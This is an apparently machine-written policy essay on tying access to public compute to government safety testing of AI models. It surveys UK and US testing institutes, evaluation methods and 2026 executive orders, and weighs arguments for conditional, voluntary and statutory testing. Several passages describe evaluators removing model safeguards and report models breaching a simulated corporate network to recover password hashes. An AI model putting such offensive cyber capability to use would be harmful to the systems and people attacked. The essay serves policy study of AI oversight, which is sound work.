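# Making Access to Public Compute Conditional on Government Safety Testing of AI Models

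## Public compute, safety institutes and what a testing condition is

Governments supply some AI developers with computing power ("compute") by granting time on state supercomputers, paying part of their computing bills, or providing public land for data centres. The UK and the US also run institutes that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and rely on developers to share unreleased models voluntarily. A testing condition would require developers that take public compute to let a government body evaluate the resulting models. Researchers proposed a graduated version in 2023, and a US executive order of January 2025 included a similar term in its plans for data centres on federal land.

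### Why developers need compute, and how states supply it

To build a model like those behind today's chatbots, a developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through specialised chips, adjusting the model's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights). Engineers measure this work in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations, and the largest training runs keep many thousands of chips busy for weeks or months. Developers pay for this because more training compute has tended to produce more capable models, a correlation that researchers express in "scaling laws". The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, has used training compute as a rough guide to which models merit testing. It acknowledged in an October 2024 post, *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, that this method could miss other risky systems.

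Running a finished model takes compute too. When UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic, on simulated cyber-attacks, the model's results kept improving up to the test's limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and the testers expected further gains beyond that. A developer short of chips therefore trains weaker models and also gets worse results from the models it has.

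Public compute means computing capacity that a state owns, pays for or makes possible. It comes in three forms.

The most direct form of support is machine time. The University of Bristol operates Isambard-AI, the UK's most powerful public computing facility, with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, allocates time on it. Under the entry-level route in UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, researchers at UK universities and companies can apply for up to 10,000 GPU-hours, to use within three months. A GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour, so the maximum award would keep four or five chips running day and night for three months, or occupy the entire machine for a little under two hours. The award does not include cash.

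Companies face an extra rule because free compute counts as a subsidy. UKRI caps the award as a share of the project's total cost, at 70% for a small firm doing industrial research and 25% for a large firm doing experimental development. UKRI also screens for security risks in international collaboration and prefers projects that fit government priorities. Its published call doesn't require recipients to submit models for testing, although the binding terms come later, in an offer letter. The University of Bristol's *Isambard AI Project Description*, a schedule to the grant that paid for Isambard-AI, does list support for research on "frontier risk mitigation, particularly AI safety" among the grant's purposes.

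States can also subsidise compute that others own, by paying part of a developer's bill or issuing credits that a commercial cloud provider accepts. The government then cannot shut off the hardware or see what the developer trains, so any leverage it has comes from the funding.

The state's role is even smaller when it provides land and power. It leases a site or helps with permits and electricity, and a private company buys the chips and runs the data centre. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* listed the use of federal land for data centres among the policies that carried over from President Biden to President Trump. This form matters most to the largest developers, who can pay for chips but struggle to find sites with enough electricity. It is also the least like what most people would picture as a public computer.

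### What a safety institute does with a model

A safety institute is a government body that evaluates advanced AI models. The UK founded the first one in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The American one, also originally called the AI Safety Institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with much the same job. By October 2026 it had its present name, which NIST gives along with its duties in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The likely reason for the change is that the president had ordered agencies the month before to stop writing "artificial intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump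 tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

Neither body licenses anything. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from the UK's science and technology department, DSIT, said the institute would not be a regulator, would not designate any system as "safe", and would not be responsible for release decisions. A year later, the institute's staff gave a scientific reason for some of this restraint, judging that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to certify a model as safe.

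UK AISI has concentrated on models likely to match or surpass the best existing ones, and it needs the developer's agreement to get access to a model before release. That agreement is often a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of intended cooperation that usually creates no legal duty. UK AISI announced one with Google DeepMind in December 2025. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to compel access, and that it went 17 days without early access in the autumn of 2026 after the White House reportedly asked developers to hold new models back until US agencies had reviewed them.

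NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and explained that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. Safeguards make a public model refuse dangerous requests, so evaluators test without them to learn what the model could do for someone who got past them. When the agreements were announced, the US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models not yet released to the public.

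Three kinds of danger take up most of the testing. For biological and chemical weapons, the question is whether the model helps a person do something harmful that they could not otherwise manage. For cyber risk, it is how well the model breaks into computer systems. Autonomy tests measure whether a model can carry out long sequences of actions in ways that would limit human oversight. In its October 2024 post UK AISI described four methods:

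- Automated question sets cover a great deal of ground quickly. A second language model grades the answers against a rubric that human experts wrote.
- Agent tasks give the model software tools and a goal, such as finding a hidden file on a target computer.
- In red teaming, specialists spend time probing the model by hand.
- Uplift studies compare people who use the model with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search.

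The institute planned to test in steps. Light automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and reporting. A worrying result would lead to another one or two weeks of partly manual work, and a serious result would lead to expert testing that can last several weeks.

A test from December 2026 shows the whole sequence. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the institute built with realistic defences and no deliberately planted way in. The institute disabled the cyber safeguards of three OpenAI models and gave them the goal of recovering an administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password) from the company's research systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run,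 while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The institute listed many caveats, including that nobody was defending the network and that a misconfigured router had given the models a better starting position than the designers intended.

TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reported OpenAI's reply that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the product on sale had tighter protections. According to the same article, GPT-6.2 Astra was released two weeks before the findings were published. Ministers received the findings a little earlier than the public, but nobody outside the company and government could have considered them before the model went on sale.

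### The five choices in a testing condition

A testing condition requires developers who use public compute to let a government body evaluate the resulting models.

1. Which models does it cover? A model-level condition reaches only models that the developer builds or runs with the public compute. A developer-level condition reaches all of the recipient's advanced models, wherever it trained them.
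2. When does the test happen? Pre-deployment testing comes before release. Tests can also come during training, or after release when the developer adds new tools or makes a large update.
3. Who does the testing? It could be a safety institute, a private evaluator, or the developer itself with officials checking the work.
4. What follows from a bad result? With information-only testing, the findings go to the developer or the government and nobody gains a power to stop the release. A deployment veto lets government forbid or delay it. In between lie duties to fix a fault, or the loss of whatever compute remains.
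5. How much public support triggers the duty? A condition could attach to every award or only to large ones. Under tiered access, larger allocations carry heavier obligations.

An example makes the choices easier to see. Larkfield, an invented company with twenty staff, wants to build a model that helps chemists plan experiments. It wins a million GPU-hours on a public supercomputer, which is a hundred times the UKRI entry-level award and enough to run 500 chips for about twelve weeks. If each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the grant provides roughly 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Larkfield is also training a second model, a coding assistant, on chips rented commercially.

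Under a model-level condition, only the chemistry model goes to the testers, even if the coding assistant turns out to be more dangerous. The rule also gives Larkfield a reason to do its most sensitive work on rented chips. And its drafters would have to decide whether the chemistry model counts as "built" with public compute if the company trains it elsewhere and uses the grant only for the final adjustments. A developer-level condition avoids both problems, but it gives government a claim on a model it did not help fund, and Larkfield may decide that the grant is not worth that.

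Timing could hurt a company this size. If Larkfield finishes training in March and has promised customers a product in April, it has time for a light test but not for several weeks of expert work after a worrying finding. If it instead plans to release open weights, meaning that it publishes the trained parameters for anyone to run or modify, a test after release can warn people, but the company cannot recall the files. Testers can still examine such a model without the developer's help. The US centre, for instance, assessed GLM-5.2 after the Chinese company Z.ai had published its weights.

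UK AISI is the obvious candidate to do the testing because it can draw on classified knowledge of weapons, but it has chosen to focus on the world's best models, which Larkfield's is unlikely to rival. A testing condition on ordinary supercomputer grants would bring it a queue of models it would not have picked. Some of that work could go to private evaluators such as Irregular. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a large jump in cyber ability over GPT-5.6 Sol, as did UK AISI's own tests of the model. However, DSIT's founding paper argued that only governments can run tests that touch national security, because those need very sensitive information, and a chemistry model may well need such tests.

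If the testers find that the model gives a novice real help towards a chemical weapon, Larkfield receives the report and may still release the model, unless the testing condition includes a veto. A funder without a veto could threaten to withdraw the remaining GPU-hours, but Larkfield will probably have used them all by the time it has a finished model to test. A land lease that runs for decades would give the state leverage for longer.

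Whether a safety test is worthwhile depends on the size of the compute award. An award of a million GPU-hours might justify two weeks of specialists' time, but for an award of 10,000, the test could easily cost more than the compute.

### Four views of the bargain

Some people would make testing a condition of using public compute, because the state is handing out something scarce and can fairly ask for something in return. Others want testing to stay voluntary, as it was in Britain at the end of 2026. After warning that AI might soon improve itself beyond human control, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered companies the institute's help with independent evaluation but did not order them to accept it. Others would put the duty to test in legislation, because a dangerous model needs testing whoever owns the computers. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, included testing and independent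 evaluators in the principles he proposed for AI law in November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Still others would instead require developers that use public compute to publish their models' weights, so that any researcher can examine the models and build on them.

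## The case for testing as the price of large public compute

In March 2023, an independent panel published its report for the UK government's *Future of Compute Review* (2022), recommending a national computing resource for AI research. That year, in *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, Whittlestone, Avin and three colleagues called the report a missed opportunity because it gave the risks of compute-intensive AI one short paragraph and no practical recommendations. They asked the government to attach conditions to the computing power it was about to give away.

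The proposal was for tiered access, in which anyone who wanted a large allocation would have to "demonstrate responsible use or subject systems to external review or scrutiny". A developer could therefore qualify with a good risk assessment and never hand over a model. The proposal also named no reviewer, and the UK did not found its AI Safety Institute until November 2023.

The signatories worked at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR, a British think tank), a Cambridge research centre on extreme risks, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI, a nonprofit in Oxford) and OpenAI. GovAI hosted the response by Whittlestone and colleagues with a note that the views were their own. Tiered access was one of four ideas they wanted government to explore, along with reporting (and possibly licensing) of very large training runs, identity checks by cloud companies on their biggest AI customers,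 and academic access to companies' models.

### The submissions behind the proposal

Whittlestone and colleagues referred readers to two earlier submissions to the review, which asked for different things.

In August 2022, GovAI's *Future of Compute Review* (Heim and Anderljung, 2022) recommended that, if the government created a compute fund, larger amounts of compute should require additional review of "responsible AI practices". It argued that because compute is limited, officials have to choose among applicants anyway, and should consider how carefully applicants handle risks alongside scientific merit.

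*Future of compute review*, by CLTR and its co-authors, calls for government to monitor and govern the use of compute in AI development generally, not only public compute, with obligations that increase with the amount used. This scheme could apply to a company training on its own chips, whereas a testing condition on public compute can reach such a company only if it also wants public compute.

Heim and Anderljung (2022) of GovAI had described the tiers in more detail about five weeks earlier, in *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, which they sent to the US government when it was planning a similar resource for academics. They suggested that small users describe their plans, sign a code of conduct and accept spot checks. The largest projects would follow the risk-management framework that NIST was then drafting, go through an extended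 review and agree policies on publication. These projects might also face external audits or red teaming, or a few dozen researchers could get the model first and earn a bounty for any flaw they found. Ho and King (2022), in *Feedback on the National Artificial Intelligence Research Task Force's Interim Report*, recommended a tiered model of proposal and ethics review for the same US resource.

Heim and Anderljung acknowledged that setting the tiers would be hard. They suggested starting from a fraction of the compute used for the leading models and varying it by field, because the best protein-folding models need much less compute than the best language models.

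### How the argument runs

Supporters start from the fact that access to compute is easier to control than access to data, algorithms or trained models. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out that the other three are hard to control because they are easy to copy, while the owner of chips can keep people off them and measure how much each user consumes. A government that runs a supercomputer can close an account the same day, but it cannot take back a dataset it has released.

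Compute is also a rough guide to risk. Heim and Anderljung reason that models trained with more compute are usually more capable, and that more capable models have more uses, including harmful ones. Data matters too, but there is no agreed measure of its quality. Asking applicants what their model is for does not settle how risky it is either. Heim and Anderljung cite scientists who had a drug-discovery model search for molecules of maximum toxicity. It found several that it predicted to be more toxic than known chemical warfare agents.

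The rule of thumb can also fail for specialised models like the one in that example. Sastry and colleagues note that governing AI through compute is limited because some narrow models have dangerous abilities despite using little compute.

A government generally needs a law to regulate a private company's model, but it can set terms for the use of its own machine by contract. The University of Bristol's *Access Terms* for Isambard-AI are already such a contract, which users accept with a click. The university can change the terms in good faith by posting a new version online, with advance notice of material changes, and anyone who keeps using the system accepts the new version. On paper, then, it could require testing by adding a clause and giving notice. Developers who object can buy compute elsewhere, so supporters can fairly say that the condition doesn't force anyone to have their models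 tested.

Whittlestone and colleagues also stress that a testing requirement would affect few people. They wanted government to concentrate on the handful of uses that drive high-risk development and leave the rest alone. Recent figures from the UK government's *AI open access call* (2026) support their point. Projects could request between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours from a total of about 8 million, so a testing requirement that began at a million hours could apply to at most eight projects in the round, and one that began at half a million could apply to at most sixteen.

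The last argument is that if a government pays for a model that turns out to help people make weapons, it has subsidised the harm. Sastry and colleagues apply this to universities and charities as well as companies. They support giving universities and charities more compute and expect the overwhelming majority to use it well. But they warn that poorly overseen science funding in other fields has paid for "unjustifiably risky or unethical research", and conclude that subsidised compute must come with oversight. Universities are among the main users of Britain's public compute, so a testing condition that exempted academics would miss much of what the state pays for.

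The 2024 paper does not endorse a testing condition, though. Its authors say they differ significantly over which of its mechanisms, if any, would be desirable, and they give more space to using subsidies to speed up protective technology, such as AI for cyber-defence. They also recommend leaving small-scale compute out of any controls.

### What UK compute programmes ask of their users

The UK built the national resource, the AI Research Resource (AIRR), whose largest machine is Isambard-AI. AIRR's published terms contain many conditions, but none requires users to submit a model for evaluation.

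Bristol's access terms require users to follow AI law, including the EU AI Act where it applies, to share useful results with the public and to avoid commercial use. Users must answer reasonable requests for information about their use of the system. The university may suspend an account if it suspects a breach, and may close it for a serious breach or a security risk. The University of Bristol's *Schedule 1*, which reproduces parts of the grant behind Isambard-AI, lists AI safety research first among its purposes. It also names the Frontier Model Taskforce, the government team that became the AI Safety Institute, as an intended user. So the grant gave Britain's model testers time on the machine, but no role in examining what other people train there.

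When the UK government began offering AIRR compute for national priorities, its selection criteria did not include safety. Its *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) gave university and public-sector research groups a week to apply for projects in fields that included biosciences and defence. The panel considered fit with the priorities, ambition and previous experience with GPUs. By December 2025, the government had added "ethical or responsible research and innovation considerations" as a criterion in its *AIRR compute opportunity AI for Science*.

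The 2026 open access call used the same criterion, which is the closest the British system comes to the first half of the 2023 proposal, demonstrating responsible use. It falls short in two ways. Reviewers apply it equally to awards of 50,000 and 1.4 million hours, so scrutiny does not increase with the amount of compute. The reviewers, who are other applicants in the same round, are also assessing a plan, because the model does not exist yet.

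Start-ups have a separate route to public compute through Sovereign AI, a government programme that invests in British AI companies and gives some of them compute. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* provides up to a million GPU-hours per start-up, and its focus areas include next-generation models and "dual-use" systems, which have both civilian and military applications. A test would seem more natural here than in any other British offer. Companies go through due diligence and must obey the law, specifically including copyright law, but submitting a model for testing is not among the published conditions.

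*UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push* (Tarre, 2026) reported that the London start-up Cosine would receive 500,000 GPU-hours to train a coding model, and that the programme's venture arm had secured an option to join Cosine's next funding round. In at least this case, the government was evidently able to bargain over compute, and it asked for a chance to invest.

Private terms may go further than public ones. The standard Isambard-AI terms forbid commercial use, so a company like Cosine presumably has its own agreement. Award letters can also include conditions that the calls leave out. Still, an applicant reading the published documents would have no reason to expect a safety test.

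Other conditions are much stricter. Under the UK government's *Cloud access call*, users who ignore the system's operating procedures risk civil and criminal liability, including imprisonment. Because officials already attach serious penalties to compute access to protect the machine's security, a general dislike of conditions is a less likely explanation for the missing testing clause.

The idea returned in February 2025 in *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on AI and society. The report drew on interviews with more than twenty policymakers and experts in several countries, and recommended that governments explore conditions on access to public compute. These could include safety testing, designed with help from regulators and standards bodies. Unlike the 2023 group, Davies and Vipra worried mainly that private firms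 would capture the value of public investment. They also cautioned that overly strict requirements could put off valuable research, and that specific mechanisms remained underdeveloped. By then the US had written a testing term into its plans for leasing federal land to data-centre developers.

### Does the power to refuse compute secure a useful test?

The weakest step in the case is the inference that because the government can withhold compute, it can get a useful safety test. Several things have to go right for that to follow.

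A testing condition works only if developers want the compute enough to accept the test, and many start-ups do. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports more than 200 applications in three months, for over 67 million GPU-hours. Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips would have to run continuously for about seventeen months to supply that much. With that much demand, the programme could probably fill the machine even if every applicant who objected to a test withdrew.

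Most of these developers, however, are not the kind Whittlestone and colleagues had in mind in 2023. They wrote about ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and said that governance need only apply to large, general-purpose models at leading companies. Those companies own their chips or rent billions of dollars' worth, and they do not apply to UKRI for compute. Two of the group's other ideas, reporting of large training runs and identity checks on big cloud customers, would cover these companies. Tiered access to a public supercomputer would not, at least until the state offers something the largest companies lack.

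A size threshold can also select the wrong projects for testing. The priority fields of the 2026 call included engineering biology and medical research, where a specialised model might be hazardous after a modest training run. A rule based only on GPU-hours could require testing of a fusion-energy project with 1.4 million hours and exempt a biology project with 60,000. Heim and Anderljung partly anticipated this problem by allowing for stricter requirements in high-risk domains such as health care, whatever the compute. Government would do better to set the duty by subject as well as size, although it would then have to judge applications one by one and lose some of the simplicity that made compute an attractive criterion.

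Timing is also a problem, because a developer like Larkfield will usually have used up its award before it has a finished model to test. Releasing the hours in instalments would help. The administrative tools exist, since AIRR already sets usage quotas over a project's life and the government reserves the right to pause access when urgent national work needs the machine. But a test between instalments would examine an unfinished model, so it could catch an early warning sign but would not show what the model can do after later fine-tuning or with software tools attached. The threat of no further awards might work better on a university group that applies every year than on a company that has outgrown public compute.

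A right to test is also of little use without the right kind of access. The safety institutes' practice shows that evaluators learn most from a version of the model with the safeguards removed, which a clause promising "external review" would not guarantee. Public compute has a practical advantage here. If the developer trains on a state-funded machine, the model's weights are already there, and testers could run it in place without the company sending its most valuable files anywhere. GovAI's 2022 submission includes a related proposal, that a compute fund should host models and let outsiders use them through a controlled interface.

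The condition would still require several institutions to coordinate. The University of Bristol runs the machine, UKRI and the ministry allocate the hours, and UK AISI knows how to test models. UK AISI has no power over the compute, so the contract would have to oblige the others to act on a bad test result.

The hardest condition to meet may be political. Sovereign AI exists to help British companies succeed, and it holds an option to invest in Cosine. If a test went badly, the programme would have to decide whether to withdraw compute from a company it had chosen as a national champion and might be about to invest in. Developers know this, and if they don't expect the government to cut them off, they have little reason to cooperate with a difficult test.

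## The case for keeping government testing voluntary

Some supporters of government testing oppose making it a condition of public support. They want safety institutes to test models only when developers invite them to, and government to provide land, power and grants without requiring developers to submit models in return. They argue that compulsory tests slow releases while China catches up, that a testing clause in a contract can turn into a licensing requirement, and that developers share more with testers when nobody forces them to. The Trump administration took this position in 2026. At the end of September the vice president was still praising cooperation with AI companies over regulation, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

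### What the June 2026 order set up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Two months earlier, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos. An early version of the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

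The order gave agencies 60 days to build a "classified benchmarking process", a secret set of tests of how well a model can attack computer systems. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The order does not publicly define that term.

Developers choose whether to take part. A company can ask the government whether a model it is still building would qualify. If so, it can give officials access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners". These are outside organisations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that the company and the government pick together and that get the model early to strengthen their defences. Under the order's wording, the 30 days end when these partners get the model, which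 could be some time before public release. Several news reports instead described the 30 days as running up to public release.

Under Section 3(c) of the order, none of this may be read as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The clause limits only the order itself, so Congress could still pass a licensing law, and a later president could revoke the order. Developers also could not sue to enforce the clause, because the order creates no rights enforceable in court.

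The result is information-only testing of any model that is good enough at hacking, whoever paid for the chips. Officials measure hacking ability directly, which avoids the problem that compute thresholds have with small but dangerous models. But Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the tests cover only cyber-attacks. Larkfield's chemistry model would fall outside the scheme if it could help someone make a weapon but could not hack.

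### Speed and competition with China

Earlier drafts of Trump's AI executive order were stricter. Tom's Hardware reported that one early draft would have made the review mandatory. The administration had dropped that idea by May, and the leaked draft described in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* called for voluntary access up to 90 days before wider release. Several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, wanted about 14 days, according to an Axios report cited in PixelMind AI's *Trump's AI Executive Order Lands Thursday With a 90-Day Pre-Release Window*.

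Trump was due to sign the executive order on 21 May but called off the signing that day. He told reporters that the US was leading China and that he didn't want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead", according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

Some sources in Nextgov/FCW's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) instead blamed chief executives' scheduling conflicts. A source told Axios' *AI+ Government* that the president "just hates regulation" and that David Sacks, his AI adviser, "hated" the order. Sacks, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and xAI's Elon Musk all spoke to Trump in the hours before the signing was called off. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, reported that all three opposed the order and OpenAI supported it, so the industry was divided.

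The order Trump signed twelve days later had a 30-day window. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) linked the delay and the narrower oversight to industry worries about overregulation. None of these accounts attributes the window's length to an estimate of how long a good test takes. UK AISI's planned timetable allows two to four weeks for the light tests and the partly manual follow-up. A 30-day window would therefore leave almost no time for the expert work that should follow a serious finding, and 14 days would cover little more than the light tests.

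Competition with China is a better argument against long tests than against compulsory ones. A compulsory 30-day test takes no longer than a voluntary one. A voluntary system is faster because a company in a hurry can skip the test, and companies are most likely to be in a hurry when a rival is about to release a similar model. Developers can also limit the delay by involving officials while a model is still in development, as the order allows.

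### Licensing by the back door

Sacks objected to the May draft even though it already contained the clause against licensing, word for word, according to a repost of Politico's report, *Trump's unsigned AI executive order*. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) wrote in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, an analysis for the law firm Skadden, that even the voluntary framework could become the foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

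The White House tried to calm this fear when it announced the order, saying that it was not overseeing all new models because such overreach would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation" (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*). Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told O'Brien that the order was "a step in the right direction" and welcomed its voluntary character. But he worried about the NSA director's discretion over which models to scrutinise and which partners get early access, calling it a "dangerous precedent" that could let government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was clashing with.

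He had in mind the dispute in which the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, barring defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic sued. A testing condition would increase the risk he describes, because the officials judging a company's model would also control its compute or its lease. A company in a dispute with the government could lose both.

However, the administration showed in the same month that it could stop a model without a licensing system. In June it placed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, which effectively took them off the market until the company had worked with officials on security (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Voluntary testing therefore only partly protects developers from arbitrary treatment. A written test with published criteria might protect them better,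 even if it were compulsory.

### Do developers cooperate better as volunteers?

The most practical argument for voluntary testing is that a safety institute learns more from a model if the developer's engineers are willing to explain how it behaves and where to look for trouble. A contract can require a company to hand over files, but it is much harder to require candour. Voluntary testing also fits the order's stated policy of "working collaboratively with the private sector". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, notes that participating companies may face more probing questions about a model's design, its training data and their own red-teaming results. Companies will answer such questions more freely if they trust the people asking.

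Leading developers did take part in voluntary testing in 2026. In May, company sources told Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) that they were cooperating with the White House's plans, when some officials wanted first access to models without the power to block them. OpenAI worked with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 in July, and Google handed over its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before releasing it the same month. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, welcomed the June order but did not call for voluntary arrangements to be permanent, and said that safety frameworks should come from "democratic institutions".

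The July cases are weaker evidence than they look, because both came after the export controls on Anthropic. OpenAI and Google may have cooperated because they found the process useful, or because they had just seen what could happen to a competitor. Only the first motive supports the argument that volunteers make better partners, and one summer of cases is not enough to tell which motive they had.

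### Grants without a test

Section 2(e) of the order gave the White House budget office 30 days to find out whether any federal grant programme had funds for applicants "developing advanced AI vulnerability detection", meaning tools that find security flaws. It does not require those applicants to submit a model for review, and the section on early access does not mention grants, so a company could accept a grant and still decline testing.

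The June order does not mention compute, federal land or data centres. A separate July 2025 order covers data centres. Three days after signing the June order, Trump issued a national security memorandum that told defence, energy and intelligence officials to help industry make data centres more secure. The Congressional Research Service says this could include joint testing, but it describes the work as cooperation with companies and does not mention any conditions on federal support.

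Keeping support separate from testing suits an administration that sees new data centres as part of the race with China. Trump has said that China "could not be happier" about American opposition to building them, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. From that point of view, a test attached to a land lease is one more obstacle to construction. But if a site with enough electricity lets a developer train its next model many months sooner, the developer could accept a 30-day test and still save time. The speed argument is therefore weaker against a testing condition than against a law that requires every developer to be tested and offers nothing in return.

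### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but it would not describe the contents or say when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Under the June order, the framework should set rules for confidentiality, security and intellectual property while the government holds a model. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had commented on a draft. The order makes the benchmarks secret but not the framework, so outsiders had expected to read it. An official told Axios that the framework being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

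Companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed the arrangement at a meeting in Washington the next day. Those present agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), while smaller labs complained that they had not been kept informed. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

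By September the White House had still not published the framework. CBS News found that neither the administration nor the companies had to release the results of a review or say whether one had taken place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted its Astra model, and he called the process "productive". The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, asked the White House in a letter to publish the framework.

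Secrecy particularly undermines voluntary testing, because public embarrassment is one of the few things that might stop a developer from refusing, and a refusal that stays secret causes no embarrassment. *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, a commentary in Homeland Security News Wire, also warned that a hidden regime could become as prescriptive as licensing and invite suspicions of cronyism. Officials have good reason to hide test questions that would help attackers, but that is not a reason to hide the criteria or the list of participants.

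The newest arrangements rely on companies to check themselves. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on controls and audits. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the dates the White House announced after a follow-up meeting on 3 December. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They would also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by that date. None of these milestones commits a company to give government testers a model.

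### Declining the test, or leaving

The main objection to voluntary testing is that a developer can decline to take part, or take part once and then stop. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps in coverage if major developers stay out, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. A company that expects a bad result has the strongest reason to stay away. UK AISI has already lost voluntary early access once, for 17 days.

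In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026), Mingyan Liu proposes strengthening the order without making it compulsory. She objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. She suggests that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. These centres do not depend on developers' money, and they already have secure facilities and staff with experience in AI and cybersecurity. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

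These changes would make the results more credible and answer some of Londoño's worry about favouritism. That might persuade a wary company to join, but not one that does not want the test. Liu also accepts that an extra assessor would take time and resources, which matters when the window is only 30 days.

Defenders of voluntary testing can reply that refusing has consequences even without a penalty. Levi and colleagues warn that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage when seeking government contracts, early access to federal cybersecurity resources or trusted partner status. The law firm Arnold & Porter made a related point about the September accord in *What's In A Name?* (2026), writing that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. That could matter if someone later sues a developer over harm from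 an untested model.

They can also point out that a testing condition has part of the same weakness, since a developer can avoid the test by declining the public compute. But once a company accepts and depends on a public machine or a federal site, it has something to lose by leaving, whereas a company in the voluntary framework can leave and keep everything it has. And if developers stay in the framework because they might otherwise lose government contracts, the government is already penalizing refusal under unwritten terms.

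## The case for requiring tests by law, whoever owns the computers

A developer can refuse a voluntary test, and it can avoid a testing condition on public compute by paying for its own chips. Supporters of a general legal requirement think the need for a test depends on what a model can do, not on who paid for the chips.

The developers with the most capable models are the least likely to need public compute. California's *Senate Judiciary Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) quoted a Washington Post report that Meta aimed to buy 350,000 AI chips while Stanford's language-processing group had 68. Isambard-AI has less than 2% as many chips as Meta aimed to buy.

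The committee was explaining why California should plan a public computing cluster to help universities take part in a field that companies had come to dominate. A testing condition on such a cluster would add weeks of work for the Stanford group and none for Meta. The state may be entitled to ask the Stanford group for a test because the group would be using public money, but that doesn't justify exempting Meta.

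A general rule also still applies when a developer changes supplier. Larkfield, the invented start-up, could avoid a testing condition by moving to rented chips, but a statute based on the FLOP used in a training run would apply wherever the run took place. Companies can try to stay under the threshold or out of the jurisdiction, but both are harder than renting from someone else.

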